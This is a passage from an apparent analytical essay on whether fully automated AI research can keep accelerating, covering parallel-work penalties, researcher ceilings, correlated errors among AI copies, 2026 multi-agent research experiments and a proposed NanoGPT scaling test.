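doublings of software. With m = 0.5 and room for 16 times as many researchers, that takes eight doublings. At λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the pace of research triples over those eight doublings, then falls by 7% with each further doubling. Software would have to double another 16 times before the pace returned to where it started. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Trammell, allow for this kind of change by not assuming constant exponents, and warn that self-sustaining acceleration at one point in time need not last.

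A high enough ceiling on the number of researchers who can usefully work at once might never matter, because software could reach its own limits first. Forethought assumes that software is ten tenfold improvements (33 doublings) from those limits. If so, and if m is 0.5, a ceiling of 100,000 times the starting workforce would be high enough.

The ceiling could also be close enough to limit research immediately. Suppose full automation gives a company a thousand times as many researchers, but with its tools it can coordinate only ten times as many as it had before. With λ = 0.6, research would become 4 times as fast instead of 63. Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to raise the ceiling, perhaps by a lot, because AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. But the switch happens only once, so it increases H without necessarily increasing m.

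The ceiling limits only the number of researchers, and Trammell lists improving research taste as a separate way for automation to speed up research. In the example with m = 0.5, a 7% improvement in taste with each doubling of software would be enough to stop the slowdown, if taste multiplies the pace of research directly. Trammell also notes that AI researchers presumably won't leave to start rival companies, which some growth models suggest would help technological progress greatly.

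### When the easiest work to divide comes first

The penalty on parallel work could get worse as the number of researchers grows, instead of there being a ceiling on how many can usefully work at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider this in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, crediting the point to Trammell. AI researchers could first take on the tasks that are easiest to do in parallel. Each further group of researchers would then have less work to share, until almost all that remained was waiting for experiments that have to happen one after another.

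MacAskill and Moorhouse represent this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort, S:

growth rate = θ ln(S)

The units of research effort, S, are chosen so that its exponent is 0.75 today, so a 1% increase in effort raises the growth rate by 0.75%. Under this rule the exponent is 1/ln(S), so it falls as effort grows. Multiplying effort by ten million raises annual productivity growth from 1.5% to 19.6%, about 13 times as fast, and lowers the exponent to 0.06. With a constant exponent of 0.75, the same increase in effort would make growth about 178,000 times as fast.

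A simple example shows why a logarithm might fit. Suppose the best next experiment depends on the result of the last one, and each experiment has two possible results. A team can save time by running the first experiment and the follow-ups to every possible result at once. Covering two steps takes three experiments, covering three takes seven, and covering ten takes 1,023. Each extra step roughly doubles the number of experiments, so the number of steps a team can cover at once grows only with the logarithm of its resources. In Trammell's extreme version of this problem, a model with ten trillion one-bit weights has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store, let alone test.

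The logarithmic rule is very unfavorable to self-accelerating research. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and putting it back divides the growth rate by A^β. On fixed hardware, progress then accelerates only until research effort has grown by a factor of

e^((r−1)/λ)

where λ is the exponent at the start and r is λ/β at the start. With λ = 0.75 and r = 1.5, effort can grow only 1.9-fold, less than one doubling, before the pace begins to fall. With r = 3, it can grow 14-fold. Automation might increase effort by more than that in a single jump, so research could become much faster overnight and then slow down from there. No value of r would be high enough for acceleration to continue forever.

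MacAskill and Moorhouse don't adopt this rule for their main forecast, which concerns technology in general. They use a constant exponent of 0.75, but say it might be closer to 1 for AI. They cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who argue that about half of the apparent penalty on parallel research arises because the most able people go into research first, so average ability falls as more researchers join. Extra copies of an AI are as able as the first. If removing half the penalty raised the exponent from 0.75 to 0.875, the threshold λ/λ' would fall to 0.86. This is a good reason to expect a smaller penalty for moderately sized AI teams, but it doesn't apply to experiments that have to be run one after another.

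### Copies that coordinate easily and make the same mistakes

According to Trammell, AI research has two bottlenecks. One is the serial depth of experiments, or how many computations within and between them have to happen one after another. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but don't shorten this sequence. The other is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can make different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

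AI copies can share their notes in seconds. They can also start with the same weights and the same context (the text and data a model can use while it works). They don't need years of education or time to settle in.

But copies may share blind spots. Trammell argues that this could limit their progress even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as intelligent as Einstein, because a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

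This effect could be severe. Suppose many copies estimate how promising a research direction is, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Averaging the estimates of 100 copies is then only as accurate as averaging about nine independent estimates, and no number of copies can match more than ten. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two. For n copies with correlation c, the equivalent number of independent estimates is n/(1 + (n−1)c), which approaches 1/c as n grows.

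On this interpretation, the ceiling would rise with m = 0.5 only if the correlation between copies fell by 29% with every doubling of software. Trammell thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones by giving copies different further training or letting them learn from different experience. Shared errors also matter less where experiments are cheap, because a test can expose a mistake that every copy makes. They matter most when choosing a long, expensive project whose results nobody can check until it ends.

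Sharing more information can make the problem worse. In *AReaL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had teams of four AI agents speed up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Some teams worked independently, some shared their findings, and some shared findings while each agent had a specialized role. Across seven combinations of task and underlying model, the specialized teams' kernels ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than the independent teams' kernels, and 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from teams that only shared.

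These ranges imply that sharing alone sometimes made kernels slower. The specialized team never beat the independent team by more than 27.5%, so in the combination with the 33.9% gap, the sharing team's kernels must have taken at least 10% longer to run than the independent team's. In the combination with the 1.3% gap, sharing alone helped slightly.

Zhou and colleagues also limit how problems spread. A leader agent passes an unsolved problem to at most one other agent, so that the whole team doesn't pursue the same uncertain diagnosis, but it can share a supported solution more widely. This is parallelization technology in Trammell's sense, and the results suggest that it can get more from the same number of agents. Because every team in the comparison had four agents, the experiment doesn't show how much adding one more agent, or hundreds more, would help.

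### What happens with more agents

Other experiments from 2026 do vary the number of agents, though mostly between one and ten. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes (2026)* counts how many trials agents complete per hour as they look for better ways to train models. One agent completed 2.26, ten general-purpose agents completed 16.79, and ten agents with specialized roles completed 18.15. The two ten-agent rates are 74% and 80% of a perfect tenfold increase.

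Read as exponents on the number of agents, these figures are 0.87 and 0.90, well above most estimates of λ. But they measure how many trials the agents complete, not how much progress they make. Ten agents that all tried the same idea would complete as many trials as ten that tried different ones. The figures therefore reflect delays in running the work but not duplication, the main reason for a penalty on parallel research.

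*AutoScientists* (2026) instead measures the progress that a single agent and a group of agents made in improving the training of a small language model. The group had organized itself into three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimizer (the method that adjusts the weights). The group reached a given level of performance in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. In another comparison, the group found seven improvements in 93 experiments and the single agent found none in 100.

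The group needed about half as many experiments as the single agent. If parallel work mainly produced duplicates, it should have needed more. Dividing the problem into separate areas apparently made each experiment more useful. But the comparison doesn't measure elapsed time, and the organization of the work differed along with the number of agents. It also covers only two numbers of agents, so it can't show when adding more would stop helping.

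*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tests a system on 30 machine-learning competitions. Each AI worker has its own GPU, and when it finishes, it starts on a new variation of an earlier solution without waiting for the others. Eight workers run about eight times as many experiments as one. With eight workers, the system ranked above an average of 81.5% of competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72 hours.

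Tripling the time therefore added only 1.6 percentage points. Since the number of workers didn't change, interference among added workers can't explain the small gain. Good solutions were probably getting harder to improve, and each percentile is also harder to gain near the top of a ranking. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also varied the number of workers, from one to eight, separately from the running time, which is the right way to distinguish the two effects. If eight workers do as well in three hours as one does in 24, working in parallel has lost no efficiency.

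*ENPIRE (2026)* studies the same question with real robots. Each of several agents controls its own robot, tests its own hypothesis and shares code with the others. Adding more pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time needed to find a way to train a robot to do its task reliably. Every team had the same goal, so larger teams didn't face harder problems. But each added agent came with its own robot, so the result doesn't show how much extra agents would help if the hardware were fixed.

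Two other studies show how much time AI agents doing research spend on experiments. Agents in *Athanor* (2026) worked on post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training, for 104 hours. They spent 3.6% of their time reasoning and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took up 67% to 83% of each automated research project's time.

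These shares suggest that waiting could soon limit the speed of a single line of research, but they don't show how many lines could usefully run in parallel. A long wait also doesn't always limit the quality of the result. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* repeated eight tasks on more powerful chips, the average score fell slightly, by 0.24, so something other than computing power was limiting the agents' scores.

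### The NanoGPT test

None of these experiments has found the ceiling. The largest team had ten agents, while full automation might bring millions. Trammell proposes a more direct test. Researchers would give larger and larger populations of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train, and measure how much progress each population makes in a fixed time. They would look for the population size at which extra agents mainly duplicate work or add to the effort of coordination.

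The test could distinguish between the rules above. The table gives the initial pace of progress relative to a single agent's. Its first two rules use λ = 0.6, and the logarithmic rule starts with the same exponent at one agent.

| Agents | Constant penalty | Ceiling at 50 agents | Logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 16 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 63 | 10 | 5.1 |

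With ten agents, a constant penalty gives exactly the same result as a ceiling at 50, so researchers could not distinguish the two with experiments of the size they have run so far.

Trammell warns that the test has to separate the diminishing returns to parallel work from the growing difficulty of further progress. Starting every team from the same code helps, but a fixed time limit still mixes the two, because a larger team reaches harder problems sooner. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.4, and one agent would improve efficiency by about 10% in the time allowed. A thousand agents would improve it 23-fold. Measured in doublings, that is only 32 times as much progress, although they started out 63 times as fast. Someone who ignored the growing difficulty would estimate λ at 0.50.

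Measuring how long each team takes to reach the same modest improvement avoids this error, because all the teams then solve equally hard problems. Each agent would also need its own computing power, or a shortage of experiments could be mistaken for a failure of coordination.

Trammell also suggests looking at the history of improvements to NanoGPT's training. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, different agents could have found them at the same time. If one helps only after the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in order, and a larger team would have saved less time.

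Even a clear result would give the ceiling for only one generation of tools. To find m, researchers would have to repeat the test as software and coordination tools improve. If the ceiling rose from 50 agents to 100 while software doubled twice, m would be 0.5, and research that had reached the ceiling would keep accelerating only if r were above 2.
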